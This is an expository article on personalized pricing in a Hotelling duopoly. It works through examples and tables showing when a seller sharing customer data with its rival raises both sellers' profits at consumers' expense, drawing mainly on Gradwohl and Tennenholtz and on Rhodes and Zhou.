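# When data sharing between competing sellers harms consumers under personalized pricing

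## How two sellers compete when one knows its customers

Personalized pricing means charging customers different prices for the same product based on data about each customer. Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti (2017), in *The value of personal information in markets with endogenous privacy*, recall some early cases. In 2000 an Amazon customer found that a DVD became cheaper after he erased his browser's cookies, and the travel agency Orbitz later showed more expensive hotel offers to Mac users than to PC users. Open price differences like these anger people. A seller can instead keep one public price and send individual discounts, which Anderson, Baik and Larson (2022), in *Price Discrimination in the Information Age*, describe as easier to disguise and easier for customers to accept.

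Competing sellers seldom hold the same data. An established shop may have years of purchase records while a new rival has none, and the shop can give or sell some of those records to the rival. *Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example from online advertising. An advertiser that buys a campaign through an ad exchange receives reports about a segment of consumers, and may then use them to bid on other platforms where it competes with the exchange.

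A seller that shares all its customer data with a rival generally loses by it, while customers gain, because a better-informed rival competes harder. The European Commission wants companies to share more data and attributes the slow growth of sharing partly to "the fear of losing a competitive edge" (quoted in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022, *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*). The effects can differ when the seller chooses which customers' data to share. Some selections raise both sellers' profits at the customers' expense, and others raise profits while leaving every customer at least as well off. Explaining these results requires a model of how two sellers set prices, and most of the literature uses the same one.

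### Hotelling's line

Earlier economists had mostly assumed that every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so a merchant who undercut his rival by a penny would take all the rival's trade. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, objected that a merchant who raises his price loses customers gradually, since some live nearer to his shop and others stay with him "because he is a relative or a fellow Elk or Baptist". His model places two shops on a line, such as Main Street or a transcontinental railroad, with buyers spread evenly along it. The cost of carrying the goods home represents every reason a buyer might prefer one shop to the other.

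The model is useful for studying customer data because a customer's location on the line measures how strongly she prefers one product to the other. A seller that "knows her location" has learned this preference from her records.

Let the line run from 0 to 1, with Seller A at 0 and Seller B at 1. A customer at location θ values the product at v and pays a travel cost of t per unit of distance. Her surplus is

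- v − pA − tθ if she buys from A at price pA,
- v − pB − t(1 − θ) if she buys from B at price pB.

Production costs nothing, so a seller's profit on a sale equals the price. Each customer buys one unit from one of the two sellers. Economists call this assumption full coverage and ensure it holds by requiring v to exceed 2t. The assumption is standard, but Anderson and colleagues warn that it matters more than usual in models where targeting can raise public prices, because real customers would stop buying if prices rose far enough. The worked examples below use t = 1 and v = 3.

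Suppose first that neither seller has any data. Each must then charge everyone the same price, its list price. The customer who is indifferent between the two shops stands at

θ = 1/2 + (pB − pA)/(2t),

and A sells to everyone on her left. If A raises its price slightly, it earns more on each sale and loses a few customers near the dividing point. These two forces balance at pA = (t + pB)/2, and by symmetry B's best price is (t + pA)/2. Only one pair of prices satisfies both equations: pA = pB = t. The market splits at 1/2 and each seller earns t/2. Hotelling obtained the same prices as a special case of a formula that also covers shops standing further in from the ends.

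Consumer surplus, the total across all customers of product value minus price and travel cost, is v − 5t/4. In the worked example, both prices are 1, each seller earns 0.5, and consumer surplus is 1.75.

### When Seller B knows every location

Suppose Seller B knows every customer's location and Seller A has no data. A still posts one list price. B can make each customer an individual offer after seeing that price.

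B's problem is the easier one, so start there. A customer at θ can always walk to A and get v − pA − tθ. B wants the highest price that keeps her, which is the price that makes the two shops equally good for her. Setting the two surpluses equal gives

pB(θ) = pA + t(2θ − 1).

B can charge A's list price, plus the travel she saves by coming to B, or minus the extra travel if B is the farther shop. For customers close enough to A this formula goes below zero. B will not pay people to take its product, so its offer to them stops at zero and they buy from A. The last customer A keeps stands where the formula equals zero:

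μ = 1/2 − pA/(2t).

Seller A can work all this out in advance. It knows that a list price of pA will bring it the customers from 0 to μ and nobody else, so it chooses pA to maximize

pA × (1/2 − pA/(2t)).

The derivative is 1/2 − pA/t, which is zero at pA = t/2. Substituting this into the expression for μ gives μ = 1/4. Seller A therefore serves the customers in [0, 1/4) at a list price of t/2, and Seller B serves the rest at personalized prices of max{t(2θ − 1/2), 0}. These prices rise linearly from zero for the customer at 1/4 to 3t/2 for the customer at Seller B's location.

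A serves a quarter of the market at a price of t/2, so its profit is t/8. B serves the other three quarters at an average price of 3t/4, so its profit is 9t/16. B leaves each of its customers exactly as well off as she would have been at A, so every customer on the line gets a surplus of v − t/2 − tθ, whichever shop she uses. Average consumer surplus is therefore v − t.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz use this no-sharing outcome as the baseline for judging every kind of sharing. In the worked example, A earns 0.125, B earns 0.5625, their joint profit is 0.6875, and consumer surplus is 2.

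The baseline differs from the market without data in ways that vary along the line:

| Customer's location | No data: seller and price | Her surplus | B informed: seller and price | Her surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, 1.00 | 1.90 | A, 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | A, 1.00 | 1.60 | B, 0.30 | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | B, 1.00 | 1.60 | B, 0.70 | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | B, 1.00 | 1.75 | B, 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 | B, 1.00 | 2.00 | B, 1.50 | 1.50 |

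Customers to the right of 3/4, who are most attached to B, pay more because B knows their preferences. Everyone else gains, because A's most profitable list price falls by half once B can tailor an offer to each customer. In total, customers are better off than if neither seller had data, and the sellers jointly earn about a third less. Economists who write that sharing harms consumers are therefore comparing it with a market in which one seller's data has already lowered most prices.

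### A's list price as the other option

A quarter of the market pays A's list price, but that price affects what far more customers pay. B's customers compare its offer with what they would get from A, which economists call their outside option. If A lowers its list price by ten cents, B must lower its price to each of its customers by ten cents or lose them. If A raises its list price, B can raise its prices too.

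In the monopoly case in Montes and colleagues, a single seller that knows every customer's location charges each one her full value minus her travel cost, leaving her no surplus. With v = 3, the customer at B's door would pay a monopolist 3. In the baseline she pays 1.50, only because she could buy at the list price from the seller at the other end of the line, though she never does. *The Source of Data Value* (2026), which studies how platforms earn money from customer data, has the same list price of one half in its baseline, and it is also the customer's outside option there. In that model, customers close to the informed seller keep so little surplus that some may stay out of the market.

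B's interest in a high list price at A is even clearer when customers are spread unevenly along the line. A may then have several list prices that earn it the same profit. A is indifferent among them, but Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023) show that B prefers the highest, because a higher price at A lets B win more customers and charge each of them more.

The baseline is also inefficient because customers in [1/4, 1/2) buy from B even though they are closer to A. For a customer at 0.4, buying from A costs 0.50 plus 0.40 in travel, and buying from B costs 0.30 plus 0.60. The totals are equal, and B gets the sale. A would be willing to sell to her for 0.15, which B could not match even by giving its product away. But A cannot recognize her, so it would have to offer the same price to all its other customers. Cutting its list price to 0.20 would attract everyone up to 0.4 but earn A only 0.08,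 less than the 0.125 it earns at 0.50. Across the whole group, the unnecessary travel costs t/16. Data about these customers is worth more to A than to B, which is one reason a trade in data can make both sellers better off without making anyone worse off.

The exact figure of t/2 depends on B knowing every customer. Montes and colleagues add a second group of customers, equal in size, whom neither seller can identify. The uninformed seller then has more to lose from a low list price, so it charges 5t/7.

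### The order of moves

The derivation relied on B seeing A's list price before making its offers. With sharing added, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz set out the full sequence as follows:

1. Seller B gives Seller A the data on which they have agreed, and A makes any agreed payment.
2. Seller A announces its list price.
3. A customer arrives, and each seller that knows her location offers her a personalized price. If both know it, they make their offers at the same moment.
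4. She chooses a seller and buys.

A personalized price replaces the list price for the customer who receives it. Since B knows every customer, none of them faces B's list price, and the analysis can ignore it. A customer who finds a list price and a personalized price equally good takes the personalized one. Anderson and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the seller making the personalized offer has already seen the list price and could always improve its offer slightly to be sure of the sale.

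The second step comes before the third for a technical reason as well as a realistic one. If the sellers set all their prices at once, B would leave its customers just barely willing to buy from it, and A could then win a whole block of them by cutting its list price slightly. Montes and colleagues prove that no stable pair of prices exists in that case unless the sellers randomize. Setting the list price first avoids the problem. The convention comes from Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*. They found that rival sellers would both choose to price by location, even though both might earn more with uniform prices.

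This convention matters a good deal for some questions. A later paper that reuses the title *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy* and adds a subtitle has the discriminating seller move first, and the sellers' choice of pricing policy then depends on how highly customers value the product. In *Endogenous location and pricing policy*, Aguirre (2026) lets both sellers set randomized prices simultaneously in a version where they also choose their locations. In one of the two sequences Aguirre studies, mutual uniform pricing can be a stable outcome, and both sellers do better under it than under mutual discrimination. Anderson and colleagues conjecture that list prices would on average be higher under simultaneous pricing, because a seller could no longer post a low list price in advance to discourage its rival from undercutting. The baseline figures therefore suit markets where list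 prices are public and slow to change while personal offers are quick. This timing is an assumption, though it describes much of online retail reasonably well.

### What sharing changes

A sharing rule specifies which customers' locations B gives to A, and what A pays for them. B might share no locations, all of them, or only those of customers between two points on the line. If a customer outside the shared set arrives, A learns only that she is not in the set and offers her its list price.

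Gradwohl and Tennenholtz distinguish two consequences of sharing data. The direct effect is the change in the price a customer faces because B shared her own data. The customer at 0.8 pays B 1.10 in the baseline. If B tells A where she is, A can offer her a personal price as low as zero. B can then keep her only by charging at most 0.60, the travel cost she saves by buying from B. She gains 0.50 and B loses the same amount. For a customer close to A, the direct effect is a higher price. The customer at 0.1 pays A's list price of 0.50 in the baseline, which A keeps low to avoid losing other customers. Once A knows how strongly she prefers its product, it charges her 0.80.

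The indirect effect is on customers whose data B doesn't share. A sets its list price based on the people who might pay it, so when B's data lets A deal with some of them individually, A may want a different list price for the rest. Suppose B shares its data on the customers in [0.22, 0.5). The only people who might still pay A's list price are those between 0 and 0.22, who are fairly loyal to A, so A raises the price from 0.50 to 0.56 without losing any of them. The customers at 0.1 and 0.8 each pay 0.06 more, although B shared no data about either. The customer at 0.8 buys from B, which can charge more because buying from A has become more expensive. This effect is greatest under the sharing rule that earns the sellers the most.

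### Judging a sharing rule

Sellers will adopt a sharing rule only if it is individually rational, meaning that each is at least as well off as in the baseline after any payment. The rule that shares [0.22, 0.5) raises A's profit from 0.125 to about 0.202 but cuts B's from 0.5625 to 0.53, so B would not agree to it without payment. Because joint profit rises from 0.6875 to about 0.732, any payment from A to B between roughly 0.033 and 0.076 leaves neither seller worse off than in the baseline. In general, some payment can make a rule acceptable to both sellers if the rule raises joint profit, but no payment can if the rule lowers it.

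A sharing rule can raise total consumer surplus while making some customers worse off, so the two effects need separate tests. A sharing rule is Pareto-improving if it leaves each seller and every customer at least as well off as in the baseline and makes at least one of them strictly better off.

The same rule passes the first test because it raises total consumer surplus slightly, from 2 to about 2.018 by the formulas of Gradwohl and Tennenholtz. It fails the second because three quarters of customers lose. Those to the left of 1/4 and those to the right of 1/2 all pay more than before, most of them by 0.06. Customers between 1/4 and 1/2 stop making the long trip to B and gain 0.25 each on average, which outweighs the others' combined losses. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the rule. The customers who lose are not compensated, since the payment that makes the rule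 acceptable passes only between the sellers.

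## What happens when all the data is shared

The simplest sharing rule gives Seller A everything that Seller B knows. A can then make a personal offer to every customer, so nobody pays A's list price and the indirect effect disappears. Only the direct effect remains, and it now applies to every customer on the line.

### Prices and profits

The sellers now compete for each customer separately. Take one at θ < 1/2, who is closer to A. B will go as low as zero to win her, because production costs nothing and any positive price is profit. At a price of zero, B's product gives her a surplus of v − t(1 − θ). A can charge up to the price that leaves her equally well off:

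v − pA − tθ = v − t(1 − θ), so pA(θ) = t(1 − 2θ).

The roles reverse to the right of 1/2, where B charges pB(θ) = t(2θ − 1). Each customer buys from the nearer shop and pays the extra travel cost she avoids by going there. The price rises from zero at the midpoint to t at either shop's location.

A's profit is the integral of t(1 − 2θ) from 0 to 1/2, which is t/4, and B earns the same. Customers pay t/2 on average and spend another t/4 on travel, so consumer surplus is v − 3t/4. In the worked example, with t = 1 and v = 3, the three markets compare as follows:

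| | Neither seller has data | Only B has data | Both have all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| B's profit | 0.50 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| Joint profit | 1.00 | 0.6875 | 0.50 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Full sharing ends the wasteful trips to the farther shop, which is worth t/16. Customers gain more than that, because the sellers' joint profit falls from 11t/16 to t/2. A gains t/8 from the data and would pay at most that much for it, but B loses 5t/16 and would accept no less. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz therefore conclude that no payment can make full sharing individually rational.

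### Who gains and who loses

The totals hide three different outcomes, which Gradwohl and Tennenholtz separate by the customer's location.

Customers to the right of 1/2 stay with B, and each pays B t/2 less than before, a saving equal to A's old list price. These customers account for four fifths of B's loss, even though A wins none of them.

Customers between 1/4 and 1/2 switch to A. The customer at 0.3 used to pay B 0.10 and travel 0.70. She now pays A 0.40 and travels 0.30, so she is 0.10 better off. B loses the 0.10 she used to pay, and A gains 0.40, which equals the reduction in her travel cost. A gains more than B loses on customers to the left of 3/8, and less on those to the right.

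Customers to the left of 1/4 stay with A, which now charges them between 0.50 and 1.00 instead of its list price of 0.50.

| Customers | Change in their surplus | Change in A's profit | Change in B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | −0.0625 | +0.0625 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 1/2 to 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| All | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.3125 |

Full sharing therefore raises total consumer surplus, but it is not a Pareto improvement even if someone compensates B, because a quarter of customers lose. Those customers are still no worse off than in a market without any data, where everyone paid 1.00. B's data had lowered their price, and sharing it takes away part of that gain.

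Full sharing also lowers both sellers' profits when each starts with some data. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz divide customers into four equal groups: those known only to A, only to B, to both and to neither. After full sharing, the list prices apply only to the last group, and both sellers raise them by half, from 2t/3 to t, although no data about these customers was shared. The extra revenue does not make up for the tougher competition for the other customers. Each seller's profit falls by a tenth, from 25t/72 to 5t/16, while consumer surplus rises from v − t to v − 7t/8.

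### Why sellers personalize prices when both lose by it

The idea that personalized pricing intensifies competition goes back to Thisse and Vives, whose *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* treats the choice between one price and many as a strategic decision. Stole (2007), in a survey of price discrimination under competition, works out the profits for the same line. With t = 1, and A's profit listed first, they are:

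| | B charges one price | B personalizes |
|---|---|---|
| A charges one price | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.125, 0.5625 |
| A personalizes | 0.5625, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A earns more by personalizing whether B charges one price (0.5625 against 0.50) or personalizes too (0.25 against 0.125). The same is true for B, so the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both personalize, and each earns half of what it would have earned if neither had. Stole shows that a seller would not gain by publicly committing to a single price. The commitment would encourage its rival to price less aggressively, but the seller would benefit less from that than it would lose by giving up tailored offers.

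Without sharing, the market is in the top right cell of this table, only because A lacks data. Full sharing moves it to the bottom right cell. B could not prevent this by asking A to promise not to use the data, since using it would double A's profit.

Competition becomes so intense because a seller with personalized prices can offer a distant customer a lower price without cutting the price for its loyal ones. Thisse and Vives (1992), in *Basing Point Pricing*, quote an earlier economist's remark that such pricing "makes each consumer a competitive battleground". Stole calculates that personalizing prices would reduce the combined profit of two competing owners by t/2 but raise the profit of a single owner of both shops by t/4.

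Sellers make a profit only because customers prefer one product to the other. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *A Note on Market Segmentation and Bertrand Competition*, prove that sellers of identical products make no profit however they divide up their customers. This is consistent with the formulas above, where every profit is a multiple of t.

The result also requires that one seller's best customers be the other's worst, as they are on the line. Stole notes that when both sellers would instead like to charge the same people more, price discrimination typically raises industry profit.

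The tables describe a single round of competition. In *Basing Point Pricing*, Thisse and Vives point out that when competition is repeated, its fierceness can help sellers collude, because the threat of returning to it severely punishes breaking an agreement. Personalized prices also raise the profit available from collusion, since colluding sellers could charge each customer close to the most she would pay. But they make cheating more tempting too, because a seller can undercut the agreed prices only for the customers it would profit from winning. The net effect on collusion is uncertain.

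Recent work has cast doubt on the dilemma. In Aguirre's model of simultaneous, randomized pricing, when sellers choose their pricing policies before their locations, the only equilibrium is for each seller to charge all its customers the same price. Such sellers would have little use for customer data. This result depends on sellers being able to move, so it does not carry over directly to shops fixed at the two ends.

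The line model also assumes that data reveals each customer's preference perfectly, but in practice sellers rely on predictions, which can be wrong. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that consumer welfare falls as rival sellers' pricing algorithms become more correlated, because the sellers more often reach the same conclusion about a customer. Sharing data could plausibly make two algorithms agree more often. If so, some of the customers' gain in the line model would disappear, though the proof is about correlated algorithms, not data sharing itself.

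### Uneven customers and unequal sellers

So far customers have been spread evenly along the line. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, show that personalized prices stay the same when more customers are near the middle, because each price depends only on where the customer is. The single price that sellers would charge without data falls to t divided by the density of customers at the midpoint, because a price cut now wins over more people.

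Suppose the customer density is 6θ(1 − θ), which peaks at 1.5 in the middle. Without data, both sellers charge 0.67. When both personalize prices, customers within a sixth of either end, about 15 percent of the market, pay more than that. Everyone else pays less, and each seller's profit falls from 0.33 to about 0.19. Personalized pricing therefore need not lower every price, though it still lowers profits here.

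In a lopsided market, full sharing can also raise the sellers' joint profit instead of lowering it. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz note that full sharing is profitable for some distributions of customers, although it never earns the sellers as much as the best selective rule. Their analysis of the three groups shows how. Suppose a share w of customers are in A's half of the line and the rest are in B's half, evenly spaced within each half. A's best list price without sharing is still t/2. Full sharing changes joint profit by (5w/8 − 1/2)t, which is positive when w exceeds 4/5.

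When nine in ten customers prefer A's product, sharing all the data raises the sellers' joint profit from 0.4375 to 0.50. A gains 0.225 and B loses 0.1625, so A could pay B any amount between the two for the data. Joint profit rises because B has few close customers whose prices it must cut, while A has many loyal customers whom it had been undercharging. An established seller may therefore be willing to sell its whole database to a rival whose product most people prefer. Consumer surplus still rises by 0.05, but 45 percent of customers pay more.

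*Personalized Pricing, Competition and Welfare* (Houba, Motchenkova and Wang, 2022) allows one of two sellers to have lower costs or a better product. Each seller's best choice is still to personalize, whatever the other does. The less efficient seller never earns more when both personalize than when neither does, but the more efficient seller does if its advantage is large enough. In that case, only the less efficient seller would want to return to single prices. Total consumer surplus rises when both personalize, but the customers most attached to the more efficient seller can pay more.

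### When some customers do not buy

All of these results assume full coverage, so a higher price moves money from customers to sellers without driving anyone away. Rhodes and Zhou drop this assumption by letting customers buy nothing. In their model, each customer has her own valuation of each seller's product, and every unit costs c to produce. They compare a market where each seller charges all its customers the same price with one where every seller knows all valuations.

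With full information, the seller of a customer's favorite product charges her

c + (value of her favorite) − (value of the next best product, or c if that is higher).

On the line, with no production cost, this equals t(1 − 2θ). If the next best product is worth less than c to her, no rival can profitably serve her, and the seller charges her the full value of its product.

Rhodes and Zhou then give two conditions under which the result of Thisse and Vives holds. First, the share of customers who prefer one product to another by more than a given amount must be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward as the amount increases. In effect, weak preferences must be more common than strong ones. Second, every valuation in the market must be at least as high as the single price, so that everyone buys. When both conditions hold, personalized pricing lowers industry profit and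 raises consumer surplus for any number of competing sellers.

When the second condition fails badly enough, both effects reverse. Rhodes and Zhou calculated the tipping points for two sellers and several common distributions of valuations, measured by the share of customers who buy nothing under single prices:

| Distribution of valuations | Sellers gain from personalized pricing above | Consumers lose from it above |
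|---|---|---|
| Extreme value | 11% | 18% |
| Normal | 15% | 24% |
| Uniform | 18% | 29% |

Between the two thresholds, consumers and sellers both gain because personalized prices bring in customers whom a single price would exclude. With exponentially distributed valuations, this middle range doesn't exist, and consumers lose whenever a single price would exclude anyone. If production is free and valuations start at zero, the average price is 1 under either policy. Personalized pricing raises the share of customers who buy from 60 to 100 percent and joint profit from 0.60 to 1.00, but consumer surplus falls from about 0.67 to 0.50. The new buyers all value their favorite product at less than 1, so they add less to total surplus than the sellers gain.

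Higher costs cause the reversal in two ways. Sellers that personalize prices pass a cost increase on in full to any customer who has two products worth buying, whereas sellers with a single price absorb part of it. As costs rise further, more customers have only one product worth buying, and those customers face a monopolist that knows exactly what they will pay. Tekdir (2026) reaches a related result in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, for markets where some customers are captive to one seller and sellers compete for the others. At any given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when sellers can perfectly separate the two groups.

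These comparisons go from neither seller having data to both having complete data, whereas data sharing starts with one informed seller. Lowering v from 3 to 0.5 on the line shows the effect of sharing directly. Each customer then finds at most one shop worth the trip, even at a price of zero. Without sharing, the uninformed seller A charges 0.25 and sells to customers between 0 and 1/4, who keep a total surplus of about 0.03, while those between 1/4 and 1/2 buy nothing. B takes the full surplus of everyone on its own half.

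If B shares all its data, A sells to everyone in its half and takes the full surplus there too. A's profit doubles from 0.0625 to 0.125, and consumer surplus falls to zero. B's profit stays at 0.125, so B would accept any payment for the data. This case is extreme because the two sellers do not really compete, but it reverses every result of the worked example.

Rhodes and Zhou find the same pattern in their model when costs are high. As more sellers can personalize prices, industry profit rises and consumer surplus falls, so giving the data to an uninformed rival harms consumers. When costs are low and nearly everyone buys, a market with one informed seller can be worse for consumers than one in which both sellers or neither have data. The informed seller wins customers whom its rival would have served better, which reduces total surplus. On the evenly filled line, this loss is small and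 lower prices outweigh it. Where the loss is larger, consumers gain even more from full sharing.

Whether full sharing helps or harms consumers thus depends heavily on how many potential buyers go without the product. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, cites Thisse and Vives as well as Rhodes and Zhou in the debate over personalized grocery prices, and says the full-coverage case fits because nearly everyone buys groceries. But full coverage has to hold for the particular products that compete, and many shoppers go without a given kind of cheese or coffee when it costs too much.

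## The sharing rule that earns sellers the most

Full sharing hurts the sellers mainly because it forces B to cut its prices to customers in its own half of the line. B can avoid this loss by sharing data only about customers in A's half. If it picks those customers well, it also gives A a reason to raise its list price, and B can then raise its own prices too.

### Why sharing can raise the list price

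Without sharing, A holds its list price at 0.50 to keep the customers just left of 1/4. If A charged slightly more, B would win them with an offer close to zero. Customers nearer to A would still buy from it at a higher price, but A cannot tell who they are.

Now suppose B gives A the locations of everyone around that dividing point. A can make each of them an offer low enough to keep them, so it no longer needs a low list price to do so. The only people who might still pay the list price are loyal to A, so A raises it. This is the indirect effect, and it is lucrative for B because each extra cent on A's list price earns B an extra cent from every customer in its own half.

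Sharing other data lowers the list price. Suppose B shared only the locations of A's most loyal customers, those in [0, 0.2). A would set individual prices for them and set its list price for the less loyal people beyond 0.2. Its best list price would then be 0.30, which maximizes p × (0.3 − p/2). B would have to charge its remaining customers 0.20 less. Joint profit would fall from 0.6875 to about 0.63, and consumer surplus would rise from 2 to 2.10. Sellers who want higher prices therefore need to share data on the customers A might lose and withhold data on those A is sure to keep.

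### Sharing all but A's most loyal customers

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022) worked out this case. B shares the locations of all customers in [ε, 1/2), where ε is at most 1/4. In the earlier example of [0.22, 0.5), ε is 0.22.

A's list price comes first. B can always outbid a list price for customers to the right of 1/2, and A makes personal offers to those in [ε, 1/2). Only customers to the left of ε can end up paying the list price. The last customer whom A can keep at a list price of p stands at 1/2 − p/(2t). While that point lies to the right of ε, A can raise p without losing anyone. It stops when the two points meet:

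1/2 − pA/(2t) = ε, so pA = t(1 − 2ε).

If A raised its list price above t(1 − 2ε), it would start to lose list-price customers. The extra revenue from those who stayed would not make up for the loss, because A's list-price revenue peaks at t/2 when customers can leave, and t(1 − 2ε) is already at least t/2.

The other prices follow from the list price. Customers in [ε, 1/2) pay A the full-sharing price, t(1 − 2θ). Customers to the right of 1/2 pay B the list price plus the travel they save, which comes to t(2θ − 2ε). The profits are

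- for A, ε × t(1 − 2ε) plus the integral of t(1 − 2θ) from ε to 1/2, which is t(1/4 − ε²);
- for B, the integral of t(2θ − 2ε) from 1/2 to 1, which is t(3/4 − ε).

Everyone now buys from the nearer shop, so travel costs t/4 in total and the market as a whole produces a surplus of v − t/4. Subtracting the two profits leaves consumers with

v − t(5/4 − ε − ε²).

In the worked example, with t = 1 and v = 3, smaller values of ε have these results:

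| ε | A's list price | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.688 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.650 | 0.890 | 1.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.248 | 0.700 | 0.948 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.250 | 0.740 | 0.990 | 1.76 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.75 |

Both sellers gain in every row without any payment. B gives up the customers between 1/4 and 1/2, who were worth t/16 to it, but A's list price rises by t(1/2 − 2ε), and B collects that increase from half the market. B's net gain is t(3/16 − ε), which is positive when ε is below 3/16. Consumers as a group gain only when ε is above about 0.207, so no value of ε raises both sellers' profits and total consumer surplus unless A pays for the data.

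As ε approaches zero, joint profit approaches 1.00 and consumer surplus approaches 1.75, the same totals as in a market where neither seller has any data. Without sharing, B's knowledge of its customers forces A to halve its list price, and selective sharing removes that entire benefit to consumers. B takes three quarters of the joint profit, which the sellers would split equally if neither had data.

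With ε at 0.10, customers whose data B keeps to itself, those to the left of 0.1 or to the right of 1/2, each lose 0.30, the full increase in the list price. Together they lose 0.18. Within the shared group, customers to the left of 1/4 lose and those to the right gain, and the group as a whole is 0.04 better off.

### Sharing all of A's half

However small ε is, the few customers to the left of ε keep A's list price below t, because at a price above t even a customer located at A would rather have B's product for free. If B also shares these customers' locations, this limit disappears. A then makes a personal offer to everyone it can win, so nobody pays its list price and A loses nothing by setting it far above t.

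Gradwohl and Tennenholtz consider the equilibrium in which A sets this unused list price at v − t/2. At that price, the customer at 1/2 would get exactly nothing from buying at A, since the product's value to her equals the price plus her travel cost of t/2. Everyone farther to the right would do worse than nothing. B's customers therefore have no alternative except going without the product, and B can charge each of them all that its product is worth to her:

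pB(θ) = v − t(1 − θ).

A still charges its own customers t(1 − 2θ), because B knows where they are and would serve them at any positive price. The sellers therefore compete as hard as before for A's half of the market, while B has a monopoly in the other half.

A earns t/4 and B earns v/2 − t/8. Consumers keep v/2 − 3t/8, all of it in A's half. In the worked example:

| | No sharing | B shares [0, 1/2] |
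|---|---|---|
| A's list price | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| A's profit | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| B's profit | 0.5625 | 1.375 |
| Joint profit | 0.6875 | 1.625 |
| Consumer surplus | 2.00 | 1.125 |
| Total surplus | 2.6875 | 2.75 |

Joint profit more than doubles and consumers lose 0.875. Total surplus still rises by 0.0625, because the customers between 1/4 and 1/2 no longer make the longer trip to B.

Consumers also do worse than in a market without any data, where their surplus is 1.75, so the harm does not depend on unusually low prices in the baseline. The harm also grows with the value of the product. If the product became more valuable to customers, they would keep all the added benefit in the baseline, where competition fixes the sellers' profits, but B would take half of it under this rule. With v = 10, the rule would reduce consumer surplus from 9 to about 4.6.

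### Who gains and who loses

The change in a customer's surplus depends mostly on which side of the midpoint she is on:

| Customer's location | Did B share her data? | Seller and price before | Seller and price after | Change in her surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | A, 0.50 | A, 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | Yes | B, 0.30 | A, 0.20 | +0.30 |
| 0.49 | Yes | B, 0.48 | A, 0.02 | +0.48 |
| 0.51 | No | B, 0.52 | B, 2.51 | −1.99 |
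| 0.8 | No | B, 1.10 | B, 2.80 | −1.70 |
| 1 | No | B, 1.50 | B, 3.00 | −1.50 |

Customers whose data B shares pay the same prices as under full sharing and break even as a group. The entire loss of 0.875 falls on customers in B's half. They pay more because B shared other people's data, even though A learns none of their locations and B learns nothing new about them.

The customers who lose the most are just to the right of the midpoint. They care least which product they buy, so before sharing they benefited most from being able to choose between the sellers. The customers at 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same tastes, but after sharing the first pays almost nothing and the second pays nearly five times what she paid before.

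The rule raises B's profit by 0.8125 and A's by 0.125, so both would agree to it without any payment. B could charge A up to 0.125 for the data, or pay A up to 0.8125 to accept it. Such a payment would change how the sellers split the gain, but would not affect any customer's price.

### Why no other rule earns more

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that this rule gives the highest possible joint profit if customers value the product highly enough. Their proof compares two bounds and holds for any distribution of customers along the line.

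If a sharing rule leaves out any customers in A's half, A can sell to someone at its list price, so it sets that price no higher than t. Choosing one shop over the other saves a customer at most t in travel, so neither seller can then charge anyone more than 2t. Joint profit is therefore at most 2t.

If B shares all of A's half instead, it can charge every customer in its own half at least v − t/2. Its profit from them alone exceeds 2t whenever

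v > 5t / (2 × the share of customers in B's half).

Sharing data about customers in B's half as well only reduces profit, since A cannot win those customers and B has to lower its prices to keep them.

For customers spread evenly along the line, the condition requires v to be above 5t, which the worked example does not satisfy. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz therefore give a tighter argument for that case. If A's list price is at most t, the sellers can earn at most 3t/4 from B's half and 3t/8 from A's half, even if each customer in A's half buys from whichever seller would charge her more. Their total is then at most 9t/8. Sharing [0, 1/2] earns them v/2 + t/8, which is larger whenever v exceeds 2t, and full coverage already requires that. In the worked example, sharing [0, 1/2] earns them 1.625, compared with at most 1.125 if A's list price is at most t.

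The general condition is much harder to meet when B has few natural customers, since all the extra profit comes from them. If nine in ten customers prefer A's product, v must be above 25t for the proof to apply. The rule may still earn sellers the most at lower values of v, but this proof does not show that.

### A list price that nobody pays

The weak point of the result is A's choice of list price. Under the rule that shares [0, 1/2], A earns 0.25 whether it sets its list price at 2.50, at 0.50 or at zero. Each of these choices is an equilibrium, and Gradwohl and Tennenholtz acknowledge that in some of them the sellers earn less. The outcomes differ enormously for everyone except A:

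| A's list price | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2.50 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.625 | 1.125 |

If A's list price is zero, the result is the same as under full sharing. If it is 0.50, the price A charged before sharing, total consumer surplus doesn't change. Consumers as a group lose from this rule exactly when A's list price is higher than it was without sharing. The list price must be at least 0.625 for B to gain without a payment.

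B would like A to choose a list price of 2.50 but cannot ensure this in the model. The sellers settle the payment before A announces its list price, so the payment cannot depend on that price. A contract that tied the payment to the price would solve B's problem, but the sellers would then be agreeing on prices as well as data.

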